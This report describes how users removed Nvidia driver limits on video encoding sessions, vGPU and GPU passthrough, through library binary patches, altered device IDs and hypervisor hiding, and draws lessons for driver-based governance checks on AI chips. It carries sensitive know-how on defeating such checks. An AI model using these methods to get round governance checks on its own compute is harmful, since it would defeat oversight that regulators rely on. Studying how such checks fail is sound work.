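# How users removed Nvidia driver limits on video encoding, virtual GPUs and passthrough, and what this predicts for governance checks in drivers

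## What did Nvidia's drivers restrict, and why do it in software?

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that first drew images for computer games and now also do much of the world's AI computing. It sells them on cards under several brands. GeForce cards are for gamers and other consumers, workstation cards (for years called Quadro) are for engineers and film studios, and data-centre cards (long called Tesla) are for servers. Prices differ greatly between the brands, but the hardware often differs very little because Nvidia uses the same chip design in more than one of them. Part of the difference between a cheap card and an expensive one is in the driver, the software on the owner's computer that operates the card. Nvidia's driver has withheld certain features from GeForce cards and supplied them on professional ones.

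This report covers three such restrictions. Nvidia capped the number of video streams a GeForce card could encode at once, prevented consumer cards from using its software for sharing one card among several virtual machines, and for years blocked GeForce cards from working inside a virtual machine. Users found ways round all three. Some proposals for regulating AI chips involve a governance check, which is a function on or around the chip that reports or restricts its use to satisfy a law, licence or agreement. The Nvidia cases are among the few available records of how driver restrictions hold up, so they are relevant to any governance check that would depend on driver software.

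### From the application to the chip

Most Nvidia GPUs contain a dedicated circuit for compressing video, called NVENC. A live-streaming program, for example, uses this circuit by calling functions in an encoding library, as Nvidia's programming guide explains. This is a user-space library, a part of the driver that applications load and call. Nvidia's list of Linux driver components includes it as one ordinary file among dozens on the owner's disk.

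The library handles most of the steps in submitting an encoding request. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced the path for CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, and an encoding request takes the same broad route. The library translates the request into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer in memory. It adds an entry to a queue, then writes to a "doorbell", a register on the card that signals new work. The card fetches the commands and passes them to the right circuit. For speed, none of this goes through the operating system's core. The kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside that core with full privileges, handles only steps that need those privileges, such as mapping memory. It must first give the library access to the doorbell.

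Everything so far happens on the host, the computer that contains the card, and the host's owner can change any of it. The owner can replace the library or alter its compiled code without the source (a binary patch). The kernel module is no better protected, because the owner grants its privileges. Nvidia has published source code for the module since 2022, and anyone can compile an altered version. Nvidia now recommends the published version wherever it runs, and it is the only version that works on Blackwell and later chips. Yan and colleagues changed the module so that every write to the doorbell paused the closed library, then read out the complete set of commands it had just submitted. They were studying performance, but anyone could use the method to find out what a closed Nvidia library was doing.

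Owners have much less control over the software that runs inside the card. Modern Nvidia GPUs contain small processors that run their own firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), starts up and manages the chip. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the driver traditionally did this work on the computer's main processor, but the GSP does it by default on cards from the Turing generation (2018) onwards. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver and sits on the same disk as the libraries, so the owner can edit that file too. However, the card will not run the edited copy unless its defences have a flaw. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100, a data-centre GPU. There, the kernel module sends the firmware to the card, and a separate security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature before launching it. The Linux kernel documentation's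 *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page describes a similar chain on slightly older chips, in which code in read-only memory verifies the most trusted firmware, which then verifies the rest.

The file's location therefore has little effect on who controls it. Nvidia keeps control of the firmware because hardware that Nvidia built verifies it. Nothing comparable on the card checks the libraries or the kernel module.

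### Device IDs and virtual machines

One driver package serves many models of card, so each card reports a device ID, a number that identifies its model to the driver. Many kinds of computer hardware use such IDs for compatibility, and they work well as long as nobody has a reason to falsify them. Nvidia can also use them to sell the same chip with or without a feature, by including in the driver a list of the device IDs for which the feature is available.

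Two of the restrictions concern virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software, each with its own operating system. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and controls what hardware appears in each. It can offer a GPU to a virtual machine in two different ways.

Passthrough assigns a whole physical card to one virtual machine. In Nvidia's definition, the driver inside that virtual machine then has exclusive access to the card. A gamer who prefers Linux might use passthrough to run Windows games at close to full speed.

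Nvidia's vGPU software divides one card among several virtual machines. It needs an Nvidia driver on the host, another in each virtual machine, and a licence. Newer cards also use SR-IOV, a hardware feature that makes one device appear as several. Proxmox, which makes a hypervisor, describes a test in which an RTX A5000 workstation card with SR-IOV turned on appeared as itself plus 24 virtual devices, any of which could be assigned to a virtual machine. Proxmox notes that cards older than the Ampere generation (2020) may not need SR-IOV. Nvidia's software divides those cards without it.

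The two restrictions were therefore different in kind. Passthrough is mainly the hypervisor's job, and it would have worked on a GeForce card if Nvidia's driver had started up as usual, so blocking it took a deliberate check. vGPU is a separate product that Nvidia has to develop and maintain. Someone signing as Simon made this point in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, in reply to a user who hoped Nvidia would relax the vGPU restriction as it had for passthrough. Simon added that vGPU would probably never come to consumer cards, but didn't answer the user's question about whether the obstacle was the hardware or a lock.

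### Why a seller disables features

When a manufacturer builds a capability into a product and then switches it off, economists call the result "damaged goods". Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, argued that manufacturers may intentionally damage part of their output to price discriminate, which means charging more to customers who are willing to pay more. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of two DVD players sold by Sharp. The cheaper one could play European discs on an American television, but Sharp had fitted its remote control with a plastic cover that hid the necessary button, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it.

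An invented example shows why this is profitable. Suppose a card costs $200 to make and has 1,000 possible buyers. Of these, 900 are gamers, who would pay $500 for the full card and $480 for one without the professional features, which they hardly use. The other 100 are professionals, who would pay $2,000 for the full card but only $700 for the reduced one.

If the seller offers only the full card, the best price is $500. Everybody buys it, and the profit is 1,000 × $300 = $300,000. At $2,000 only the professionals buy, and the profit falls to $180,000. Suppose the seller also offers the reduced card at $480. A professional would come out $220 ahead by buying it, so the seller can charge at most $1,780 for the full card. The profit is then 900 × $280 from the gamers plus 100 × $1,580 from the professionals, or $410,000. Both cards cost the same to make, so the seller earns an extra $110,000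 by switching off features on some of them.

If ten of the professionals buy the reduced card and undo the restriction, each pays $480 instead of $1,780. The seller loses $13,000 and still makes $397,000. At these prices, up to 84 of the hundred could do this and selling two products would still be better than selling one.

A seller might worry more about a method that every professional could use. The seller could then charge no more for the full card than $480 plus what a professional would pay to avoid the method's trouble and risk, such as lost support or a server that fails after the next update. If a typical firm would pay $600 to avoid them, the full card sells for $1,080 and the profit is $340,000, which is still more than $300,000. The restriction stops raising profit only when that amount falls below $200. To protect revenue, then, the lock only has to be a nuisance to the customers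 with the most money at stake, even if it fails completely against hobbyists.

Which feature the seller restricts matters more than how strong the lock is. McAfee's general condition is that a reduced version is profitable when the customers who value the full product most would keep the smallest share of that value, after production costs, if they used the reduced version. Here the gamers keep $280 out of $300, about 93 per cent, and the professionals keep $500 out of $1,800, about 28 per cent. If the shares were equal, the reduced version would never be worth offering. Nvidia's restrictions fit the condition well, because someone who streams games needs only one or two video encodes at a time, while a video-hosting business may need dozens, and few gamers divide a card among virtual machines.

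This does not always hurt buyers. With 300 professionals and 700 gamers, a seller with one product would charge $2,000 and sell only to the professionals, for a profit of $540,000. Selling two versions at the prices above raises the profit to $670,000, while the professionals pay $220 less and the gamers get a card. Deneckere and McAfee noted that damaging some of the goods may leave nobody worse off.

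Restricting cards in software saves money because it needs no second chip and no change to the production line. Nvidia can also revise the restriction later, even for cards it has already sold. For example, Nvidia's earlier documentation capped encoding at three sessions, *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* by Shilov reported a rise to five, and NVIDIA's *NVENC Application Note* now puts the cap at 12 per computer for "non-qualified" cards. "Qualified" cards can run as many sessions as their resources allow. The cap covers all the non-qualified cards in a computer together, so adding a second GeForce card does not raise it. A shared count is hard to keep inside any one card, so software on the host is the natural place for it.

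Passthrough changed even more abruptly. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, GeForce chips had always had the capability, but before driver 465.89 Nvidia officially supported it only on Quadro cards. Nvidia released that driver on 30 March 2021, and the next day Kővágó (2021) reported in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine* that it enabled passthrough on a GTX 980, a card from 2014. Nvidia still did not support vGPU on GeForce cards. Its notice, reproduced in AleksandarK's *NVIDIA Enables GPU Passthrough for Virtual Machines on Consumer-Grade GeForce GPUs*, allowed a GeForce card to serve only one virtual machine and ruled out SR-IOV.

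### GeForce cards that reported themselves as professional ones

The weakness of this arrangement was already public in 2013. A hobbyist posting as Gnif owned a GTX 690, an expensive GeForce card, and wanted to run three monitors under Linux. The card could do this under Windows, but the Linux driver allowed it only on the card's professional counterpart, the Quadro K5000 (Hackaday, 2013). Gnif changed the electrical components on the circuit board that set the device ID, so that the card identified itself as a K5000 and the driver enabled the professional features. The K5000 cost about twice as much as the GTX 690 (Broekhuijsen, *Tweaker Turns GeForce GTX 690 Into a Quadro K5000*).

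According to Gnif, the ID had been easier to change on an earlier generation of cards, where owners could override it through a setting stored in a memory chip on the card. Nvidia responded by making the driver read only the ID set by the hardware. Owners then had to modify the circuit board, which they also had physical access to.

The same trick worked against the passthrough block. In *Xen VGA Passthrough*, an exchange on the Xen hypervisor's mailing list, Techer (2013) described converting a GeForce GTX 680 into a GRID K2, a data-centre model, to make passthrough possible. Techer's correspondent had done it by converting a GTX 680 into a K5000. A few months later, a participant in *GTX 760 passed through* (2013), on the same list, explained that the driver contained a list of the device IDs that Nvidia allowed in virtual machines.

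A new ID did not make the two cards identical. Another participant in that exchange pointed out that Quadro cards had quite different start-up firmware, and that the GeForce version had no code to control error-correcting memory. Broekhuijsen also doubted that the converted GTX 690 would perform like a real K5000, and noted that processing cores Nvidia had disabled in a chip stayed disabled whatever the card's ID. The conversions unlocked only what the driver had blocked, though in those days that was a lot. Looking back in 2025, a poster called gordan wrote in *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts*, the long-running forum thread on these conversions, that the drivers' lists of approved device IDs had been the only artificial obstacle.

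The three restrictions sat in different parts of the driver, and they ended differently.

| Restriction | What Nvidia limited | Cards affected | Where the check sat | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding cap | Simultaneous encoding sessions per computer | GeForce and other "non-qualified" cards | User-space encoding library | Users patched it out; Nvidia raised the cap in steps and still applies it, now at 12 |
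| vGPU | Sharing one card among several virtual machines | GeForce and some cheaper professional cards | Kernel module and vGPU software on the host | Users unlocked older cards; Nvidia still reserves vGPU for professional and data-centre models |
| Passthrough block | Use of a whole card by one virtual machine | GeForce | Kernel module of the driver inside the virtual machine | Users got round it for years; Nvidia dropped it in March 2021 |

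## How was the cap on simultaneous video encodes removed?

An encoding session is one video stream that NVENC is encoding. Nvidia's current cap of 12 sessions per computer applies only to its "non-qualified" cards, which include the GeForce range. All but the cheapest Quadros are "qualified" and so exempt.

NVIDIA gives the example of a computer with one qualified card, a Quadro RTX 4000, and three GeForce cards. If the Quadro can handle N sessions, the computer can run N + 12. If N is 15, the total is 27, and it would still be 27 with only one GeForce card, provided that card could handle 12 sessions by itself.

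Nvidia has used almost the same example for years with different numbers. *Quadro vs GeForce for Parallel Encoding*, a 2017 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, quotes an older version in which the total was N + 2. It also quotes the previous rule, which limited a computer with even one low-end card to two sessions across all its cards. Adding a GeForce card to a computer with a Quadro therefore reduced the number of sessions the Quadro could run. This also suggests that software on the host keeps the count.

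Before the cap, Nvidia controlled access to NVENC with licence keys. A participant in another forum thread, *Session count limitation for NVENC (No Maxwell GPUs with 2+ NEVENC sessions?)*, recalled using a special key and an older driver to run more than two sessions on a GTX 750 Ti, a cheap GeForce card. Later drivers let anyone use NVENC without a key but allowed only two sessions. A later post in *Session count limitation for NVENC* welcomed the switch to N + 2 as the removal of a "licensing bug".

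### What the encoder could handle

The developer who started the 2017 thread found that a third encode always failed on a Titan Xp, an expensive consumer card. The error code was "out of memory", but it appeared at every video resolution. The developer then tried two Titan Xps in one computer, with video only 512 pixels square. One encode ran on each card, and the third failed again. Another participant confirmed that this was a "true limitation (in driver)".

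Nvidia's published encoding speeds, which are for a single encoder compressing 1080p video, give an idea of how much capacity was going unused. Live video often runs at 30 frames per second, so dividing a speed in frames per second by 30 gives the number of live streams the encoder could keep up with. This estimate is reasonable because, according to Nvidia, switching between sessions adds almost no overhead. The result depends heavily on the preset, a setting that trades speed against picture quality and ranges from P1, the fastest, to P7, which gives the best picture.

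The table shows the results for three generations of card, rounded down. H.264, HEVC and AV1 are video formats, listed from oldest to newest. All rows except the HEVC high-quality one use Nvidia's low-latency tuning, which suits live video.

| Format and preset | Turing (2018) | Ada (2022) | Blackwell (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264, P1 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| H.264, P3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| H.264, P5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
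| H.264, P7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| HEVC, P5 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| HEVC, P7 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| HEVC, P7, high-quality tuning | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AV1, P7 | cannot encode AV1 | 11 | 13 |

A Turing card can encode 600 frames of H.264 per second at preset P3, enough for 20 live streams, and 229 at P7, enough for 7. The cap was 2 streams when these cards came out, so someone encoding live H.264 video could use only about a tenth of the encoder's capacity at P3 and a quarter at P7. Even at the slowest setting in Nvidia's tables, high-quality HEVC at P7, the encoder could have handled 5 streams.

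The current cap of 12 is much closer to what the hardware can do. With one encoder and H.264, it limits users only at the faster presets, such as P1 and P3. At P5 and P7, the encoder reaches its capacity before 12 streams on all three generations. The newest cards can handle more streams in the newer formats, and a Blackwell encoder can exceed 12 streams of AV1 even at P7.

Some cards have more than one encoder, and the driver spreads the sessions across them. The GeForce RTX 4090 has two working encoders and could encode about 16 live H.264 streams at P7, so the cap of 12 limits it even at that preset. The hardware limit matches the cap only with high-quality HEVC at P7, where both are 12. The 4090's chip also contains a third encoder, which stayed disabled when Nvidia raised the cap in 2023. Shilov noted in reporting that rise that Nvidia enables the third encoder on the professional cards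 that use the same chip.

These are estimates. Nvidia measured the Turing speeds on an RTX 8000, a professional card, and other cards will be faster or slower depending on their clock speeds. Video at 60 frames per second would halve the estimates, and every session also uses memory on the card.

Still, figures from other sources are in the same range. *Hack Boosts Video Encoding For Nvidia's Consumer GPUs* (Shilov, 2021) cites an Nvidia presentation according to which some professional Turing cards can encode up to 11 high-quality or 17 low-latency streams. The person who began the thread about session counts ran 25 sessions on an older card, the Quadro K4200, but the sessions shared about 240 frames per second, so each ran at under 10. A qualified card will evidently open far more sessions than it can encode in real time, and Nvidia lets the owner decide how many to run.

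A GeForce owner had tried something similar by 2018. Zhang (2018) reported converting 60 standard-definition channels on one GTX 1070 Ti in *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC*, a post to the mailing list of the free video-conversion program FFmpeg. A standard-definition picture has about a fifth or a sixth as many pixels as a 1080p one, so this was roughly equivalent to 10 to 12 streams at 1080p. The official cap was 2 simultaneous encodes, which Zhang had got past by making FFmpeg use a patched copy of Nvidia's library. Veeramachaneni (2018) replied by asking whether this was the patch published by keylase.

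### How the patch works

The account keylase publishes nvidia-patch, a free project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The research behind the patch first appeared in a Russian-language article. The project probably dates from 2016 or earlier, since one contributor's copy was created in July 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

When a program requests a new session from Nvidia's encoding library, the library opens it if the cap allows and otherwise returns an error. The early instructions for *nvidia-patch* show that the project alters only this library file. After a small change to the compiled code, the check no longer blocks extra sessions. The library opens them as it would on a Quadro, and the card encodes the video normally. Since changing one file is enough, the kernel module, the firmware and the encoder itself cannot be enforcing the cap independently.

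The method requires no knowledge of how NVENC works internally and no access to Nvidia's source code. Somebody has to find the check among the library's instructions, and then everyone else can apply the same change automatically. The project's script also backs up the original library, so an owner can undo the change.

Each change works only on particular versions of the driver. When Nvidia compiles a new version, the machine code around the check may move or change slightly, and someone has to find it again. The early patching instructions covered 11 Linux drivers, and by 2020 the list had grown to nearly 70. Another developer's *Future-proof NvENC & NvFBC patcher* is meant to avoid this work by analysing the library's machine code to find the check, instead of searching for an exact pattern. The developer credited keylase's project, made much the same change to the library, and had tested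 the tool on three Linux drivers.

Support for Windows came later. The project's first instructions for it, *Nvidia drivers patch for Windows*, covered only Windows 10 and warned that support was experimental. By 2024, *NVENC and NvFBC patches for Windows Nvidia drivers* covered Windows 7 to 11 and several editions of Windows Server. Windows has separate copies of the library for 64-bit and 32-bit programs, so the project supplies a patch for each. Owners can also apply the patch through NVCleanstall, TechPowerUp's tool for customising Nvidia's drivers, according to the site's *NVIDIA Releases GeForce 560.70 WHQL Game Ready Drivers*.

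On Windows, the altered library no longer matches its digital signature, which causes trouble for some software built on Nvidia's game-streaming features. The project therefore also supplies a change to the Windows settings that works around the mismatch. Nvidia's signature gave the cap little protection because the signature check ran on the owner's computer, where the owner could turn it off.

The project's second patch is for NvFBC, an Nvidia function that captures the screen's contents through the driver, ready for encoding. Nvidia had withheld it from consumer cards, although it is useful for streaming games and running desktops remotely. On Linux, the patch changes the capture library much as the first patch changes the encoding library. On Windows, the project uses a wrapper, which is software that sits between the application and Nvidia's library. A contributor later proposed a third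 patch, for programs that hit the cap when encoding through Vulkan, a general graphics interface. The proposal appears in Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*, a snapshot from about the beginning of 2025.

The newest Linux driver that keylase's project is known to support is 570.153.02, from May 2025. The evidence comes from detian's *nvidia-patch* (2024), a package that applies the patch on Arch Linux. On 24 May 2025 a user reported that the package failed with this driver, and detian explained that keylase's project did not support it yet. Detian released a package for the driver on 27 May. The newest Windows driver in the snapshot from early 2025 is 566.36.

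Other projects have patched newer drivers, though perhaps not to remove the encoding cap. NewReleases' *dartraiden/NVIDIA-patcher 610.57.04* records a version of a separate patching tool for a much newer Linux driver, from about September 2026. The notes for that release don't mention the encoding cap. On Windows, the tool can build a driver that already includes keylase's changes, according to its entry on Ecosyste.ms.

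### From 2 sessions to 12

The cap was two by April 2015, when crocus (2015) cited it in *OpenEncodeSessionEx failed* to explain an error an FFmpeg user had reported. Nvidia has raised it four times since, and each time users or journalists noticed the new number in the support matrix, a table on Nvidia's website that lists what every card can encode and decode.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020) reported the first rise, from two to three, on 14 June. An archived copy of the matrix from two weeks earlier still listed the limit as two. The cap rose to five in March 2023. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unlocks More Video Encoding Capabilities On Its GeForce GPUs* (2023) reported the change on 27 March, and TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* suggested that it had probably arrived, unlisted, in driver 531.41.

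The date of the next increase, to eight sessions, is less certain. arche (2024), who had been patching a card for years, asked on the Emby media server forum in September 2024 whether the patch was still necessary for eight sessions or fewer. A reply quoted Wikipedia's date for the increase, January 2024.

Kayo33 (2025) pointed out on 17 December 2025 that the cap had risen from eight sessions to 12, in a post on the forum of vMix, which makes software for live video production. vMix staff tested an RTX 5070 with Nvidia's December driver, 591.44, and ran 12 sessions. They described the test in *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* and said they had found no mention of the change in Nvidia's release notes.

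These rises also benefited people who already owned older cards. Shilov reported that the 2023 rise covered dozens of models from roughly the previous eight years. Because Nvidia had changed only the limit on those cards, it had in effect confirmed that the hardware had not been the obstacle.

### Why did Nvidia raise the cap?

Nvidia does not appear to have given a public reason for having a cap or for any of the rises. Its documentation describes the cap as part of a "licensing policy". In *How to Increase number of NVENC concurrent sessions*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, someone asked how to get past three sessions, and the reply referred them to the list of cards that could run more. A participant in the older thread about session counts had written to Nvidia's sales centre and had no answer after more than two months.

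Nvidia probably capped encoding to sell more Quadro cards. Techgage described uncapped encoding as a lesser-known perk of those cards, and said that people who wanted a practically unlimited number of streams for a home media server had needed to buy one. Nvidia's reason for loosening the cap is less clear.

Many users think the patch had made the cap pointless. One person replying to arche guessed that Nvidia "saw everyone hacking/patching the cards and decided to do it for them", and another wrote that Nvidia had realised it couldn't beat the hackers when a limit was purely in software. The dates don't support this very well. If the patch was around by July 2016, Nvidia took about four years to respond and then allowed one more session. It could have abolished the cap, as it did the passthrough block in 2021, but the cap is still there a decade after the patch appeared.

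This theory also doesn't easily explain why the 2023 increase left out some professional cards. According to TechSpot, Nvidia raised the cap to five on GeForce cards but kept it at three on the professional models that already had that limit. Keylase's project had supplied patches for Quadro drivers too, so Nvidia had no obvious reason to give up on the cap for GeForce cards only. The difference makes more sense if Nvidia was responding to what GeForce customers wanted to do with their cards.

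Many of them wanted to stream games, and a low cap could get in the way. MUSH_PL, in *nvenc error*, could not start a stream in OBS, a popular streaming program, after updating OBS and the Nvidia driver. OBS displayed an error about too many sessions and suggested closing other recording software, such as Nvidia's own ShadowPlay or the recorder built into Windows. MUSH_PL was not knowingly running any. A reader commenting on Shilov's 2023 article thought that the Windows recorder usually occupied one session and that streaming and recording a game at the same time took two more, for a total of three.

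This is a good explanation for a cap of three or five, but few people at home need 12. vMix reached that number only by running several recordings, streams and other outputs at once. Faster hardware doesn't explain a cap of 12 either. A Blackwell encoder handles H.264 at P3 only about 20 per cent faster than a Turing one, but the cap is six times what it was when Turing cards came out, and Nvidia raised it on the old cards as well.

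Competition may have had more to do with the later rises. Intel released its Arc graphics cards in 2022, and another reader of Shilov's article pointed out that they were cheaper, encoded nearly as well and had no artificial limit. Nvidia raised its cap to five in March 2023 and has raised it twice since. Arc can't explain the 2020 change, although Intel already competed with Nvidia to some extent. The developer who started the old thread about session counts had built a streaming system on Quick Sync, the encoder in Intel's processors, before looking at Nvidia's cards.

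On this evidence, streamers' needs probably explain the first two increases in the cap, and competition probably explains the later ones, at least in part. The patch may have made it easier for Nvidia to decide to raise the cap, since it had less to lose by allowing sessions that its more determined customers were already running, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Nvidia can also raise the cap considerably and still benefit from it. One person in *Session count limitation for NVENC* wanted to convert 64 television streams at once from 1080p to 720p. With unmodified drivers and a cap of 12 per computer, that would take at least six computers with only GeForce cards. A business doing this could patch the library instead, but it would then rely on volunteers for a new patch whenever it needed a new driver.

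## Why did Nvidia block GeForce cards in virtual machines, and why did it stop?

Nvidia ended its block on passthrough all at once in March 2021, but it still applies a looser version of the encoding cap. Unlike with the cap, users could defeat the block without altering any of Nvidia's software.

Nvidia put the block in its ordinary driver, which the operating system inside the virtual machine (the guest) loads when a card is passed through. When the driver started, it checked for signs of a hypervisor. According to the wiki of Looking Glass, a free program for passthrough users, the driver also compared the card with a list of models that Nvidia supported in virtual machines. If it found a hypervisor and the card wasn't on the list, the driver shut down. A Windows guest then displayed "Code 43" and couldn't use the card.

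Users could learn very little from code 43. Windows shows it for many kinds of device failure, and even an unplugged power lead on the card could cause it, according to a message quoted by Marler (2016) in *Nvidia code 43 with Ubuntu 16.04 host*.

### When the block appeared

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. It usually works with QEMU, a program that supplies the rest of the virtual machine's hardware. Williamson worked on passthrough at Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses. On 1 June, Williamson (2014) reported in *kvm*, a message to QEMU's developers, that Nvidia's latest driver, 337.88, specifically checked for KVM and produced Code 43 in a Windows guest.

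Users of the Xen hypervisor had run into a block earlier, and in 2013 they were already converting GeForce cards into Quadros to make passthrough work. So the driver probably detected Xen first, and KVM only from version 337.88.

### A bug, an unsupported case or a policy?

Nvidia does not appear to have announced the block or explained it at the time. The surviving evidence is mostly users' accounts of what its support staff told them, and these accounts differ. In *Code 43 "known bug" with Windows driver under KVM/Qemu*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user who ran engineering software and light games in a virtual machine wrote that Nvidia apparently classed the failure as "known bug, won't fix". This user had tried to complain by email and received a form reply pointing back to the forum.

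Another user contacted Nvidia's support in 2017 and described the exchange in *KVM PCI Passthrough NVidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti error code 43* (2017), a thread on a Debian Linux mailing list. The support staff said, in essence, that Nvidia did not support KVM. When the user asked about the driver deliberately disabling itself, they offered to help and asked for more information about the guest. Nvidia did not call the behaviour a policy in either account.

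The block was almost certainly deliberate, because whether the driver loaded depended on the hypervisor's name and the model of card. Williamson found that removing or changing the name KVM reported was enough to make the driver load, so nothing else about the virtual machine was stopping it. In *qemu-kvm feature request to hide hypervisor from guest*, Holer (2016) asked Red Hat for a way to conceal KVM, and Williamson replied that the models Nvidia supported worked without hiding it. Holer owned two Tesla data-centre cards. The K40c, which Nvidia supported, worked without concealment, while the older M2090, for which Red Hat had no information from Nvidia, did not.

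The block also affected some of Nvidia's professional cards, although several writers described it as a restriction on GeForce cards alone and StorageReview stated that Code 43 did not appear on Quadros or Teslas. Holer's M2090 was one exception, and the Quadro P400, a cheap workstation card, was another. DeVolder (2017), in *support in qemu-kvm for the "hidden state" feature in libvirt*, reported that Nvidia's driver failed with the P400 in Linux guests unless KVM was hidden. Nvidia had evidently exempted only a list of approved models.

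Passthrough Post, a website for passthrough users, argued that Nvidia had "intentionally contrived" the error to stop GeForce cards taking sales from more expensive ones. But after a user described a chat with Nvidia's customer support about Code 43, Williamson suspected in *Cannot fix Error 43 for GTX 680 passed through* (2015) that Nvidia had disabled the feature because of such support requests, and advised people not to bother the company about an unsupported use.

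Both motives could have played a part, but protecting sales explains the check better, because Nvidia could have refused to help with virtual machines without building a check into the driver. The check would not have led everyone to buy a Quadro, though. In 2014, one person planning a computer with two GeForce GTX 750s asked whether it would need a Quadro instead, and said the cost would then be "impossible to justify". Williamson (2014), in *Virtual gaming/workstation desktops using KVM VGA passthrough*, replied that Quadro was the only supported option but that a GTX 750 worked very well in Williamson's own virtual machine.

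### Changing the driver or hiding the hypervisor

Users could bypass the block by altering the driver inside the Windows guest with a tool called *nvidia kvm patcher*. Its documentation listed successful tests under KVM, Xen and Microsoft's Hyper-V. Because an altered driver no longer matches Nvidia's digital signature, the tool signed it again with its own certificate. As with the similar patch for the encoding cap, a new driver could require a new patch.

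The other way was to leave the driver alone and hide the hypervisor from it. A program can execute an instruction that returns information about the processor. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor intercepts this instruction and supplies the information itself, which by convention includes the hypervisor's name. Williamson's patch gave QEMU a setting that left out KVM's name. With that setting on, Nvidia's driver found no sign of KVM and started the card as usual.

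For anyone designing such a check, a hidden hypervisor is a more serious problem than a patched driver. Nvidia could have made patching harder by obscuring its code or adding tests for tampering. Neither would have helped against a hidden hypervisor, because the driver ran exactly as Nvidia had written it and reached the wrong result from false information. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a program, but it can't show that the program is receiving true information about the computer. Here that information came from the hypervisor the driver was trying to detect, and the computer's owner controlled the hypervisor.

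A driver can also look for indirect evidence of a hypervisor, such as the names of virtual devices or instructions that take unusually long because the hypervisor intercepts them. But the hypervisor supplies those devices and can influence the clocks that the guest reads, so it can hide this evidence, although doing so thoroughly takes a lot of work. A driver that shut down at every trace of a hypervisor would also have failed for customers who weren't using passthrough, because Windows can run on top of Hyper-V on an ordinary PC, where a GeForce card is supposed to work.

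Hiding a hypervisor has uses unrelated to Nvidia. KVM offers guests special features that make them run more efficiently, and Williamson pointed out that a developer might hide KVM to test whether one of these was causing a problem. Someone else might want to leave possible attackers less to exploit. QEMU could therefore include the setting as an ordinary feature, and it left KVM visible by default. Williamson (2014) confirmed in the second version of the *kvm* patch that a guest that couldn't see KVM would not know about the special features and so shouldn't use them.

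### Two detections and two disguises

Another QEMU developer, Tokarev (2014), thought the project was entering a contest it would lose, and wrote in *kvm* that if Nvidia was trying to prevent passthrough, it would add "more, cleverer, checks" in the next version. Williamson answered that more checks would annoy more users and drive them to AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics cards. Tokarev replied that the patch itself was fine, but that justifying it this way meant accepting an arms race.

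QEMU adopted the setting in version 2.1. In *Add new 'kvm' domain feature and ability to hide KVM signature*, Williamson then proposed adding it to libvirt, a widely used tool for managing virtual machines, so that people could turn it on in the normal configuration. In July 2014, Bobic noticed the QEMU patch and wanted to copy it into the versions of QEMU that Xen used (*Nvidia GeForce Passthrough Without Modifying to Quadro*).

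As Tokarev had predicted, Nvidia added another check. KVM can imitate some features of Hyper-V to help Windows guests run faster, and by October 2014 Nvidia's driver was checking for those too. Williamson wrote that Nvidia had been "throwing us some curve balls". Users of the latest driver had to turn off the Hyper-V features as well as hide KVM.

In *Hyper-v enlightments on recent NVIDIA drivers*, one user reported that turning off the Hyper-V features lowered their score on 3DMark, a graphics test, from about 10,300 to about 9,500, a loss of around 8 per cent. The same user said that many games, especially online ones, ran unevenly without the features. This is only one person's measurement, but it suggests that the second check made passthrough worse for people who had got past the first.

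When KVM imitates Hyper-V, it also reports a vendor name. A year later, in a further *kvm* patch, Williamson (2015) noted that Microsoft's documentation described this name as for reporting and diagnosis only, and proposed letting users replace it with any text of up to 12 characters. Nvidia's driver did not recognise the Hyper-V features under a different name, but Windows could still use them, so users could have the speed back.

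That was nearly the end of the exchange. Williamson (2016), in *Small patch for those that have nVidia cards*, wrote that Nvidia had detected KVM and then Hyper-V, and that users had hidden each in turn. The user Williamson was replying to had noticed that, with both hidden, Windows still detected that it was in a virtual machine, but Nvidia's driver still ran. Evidence of the hypervisor was therefore still available inside the guest, and Nvidia wasn't using it.

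There is no good evidence of a third detection. In January 2018, a user with a GTX 1060 got Code 43 in Windows after trying every known remedy, although the card worked in a Linux guest, and wondered whether Nvidia had added another check. In *NVidia code 43 with Winddows 10 guest*, Williamson (2018) replied that "nobody else is reporting new treachery" and suggested other causes, including that the host was using the same card to start up. A changed default in QEMU 4.0, rather than anything Nvidia did, later caused another round of Code 43 errors (ArchWiki, *PCI passthrough via OVMF/Troubleshooting*).

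### Where the block still worked

All known detections and disguises date from the 16 months between June 2014 and October 2015. After that, Nvidia left the block in place for more than five years without any known attempt to strengthen it. Nvidia may have seen no need to, because the block was still an obstacle for some business customers.

Red Hat's customers are the clearest example. QEMU had the hiding setting from 2014, but Red Hat left it out of the standard version of QEMU in its business product. In February 2016, Holer asked Red Hat to include it. Red Hat closed the request a week later, saying that neither it nor Nvidia supported the configuration. In 2017, DeVolder submitted a customer's patch to add the setting, but Williamson, who had written the original feature, turned it down. He said that Red Hat, as an Nvidia partner, could not "in good faith" add the setting specifically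 to enable unsupported cards, and he recommended that the customer upgrade to a supported one.

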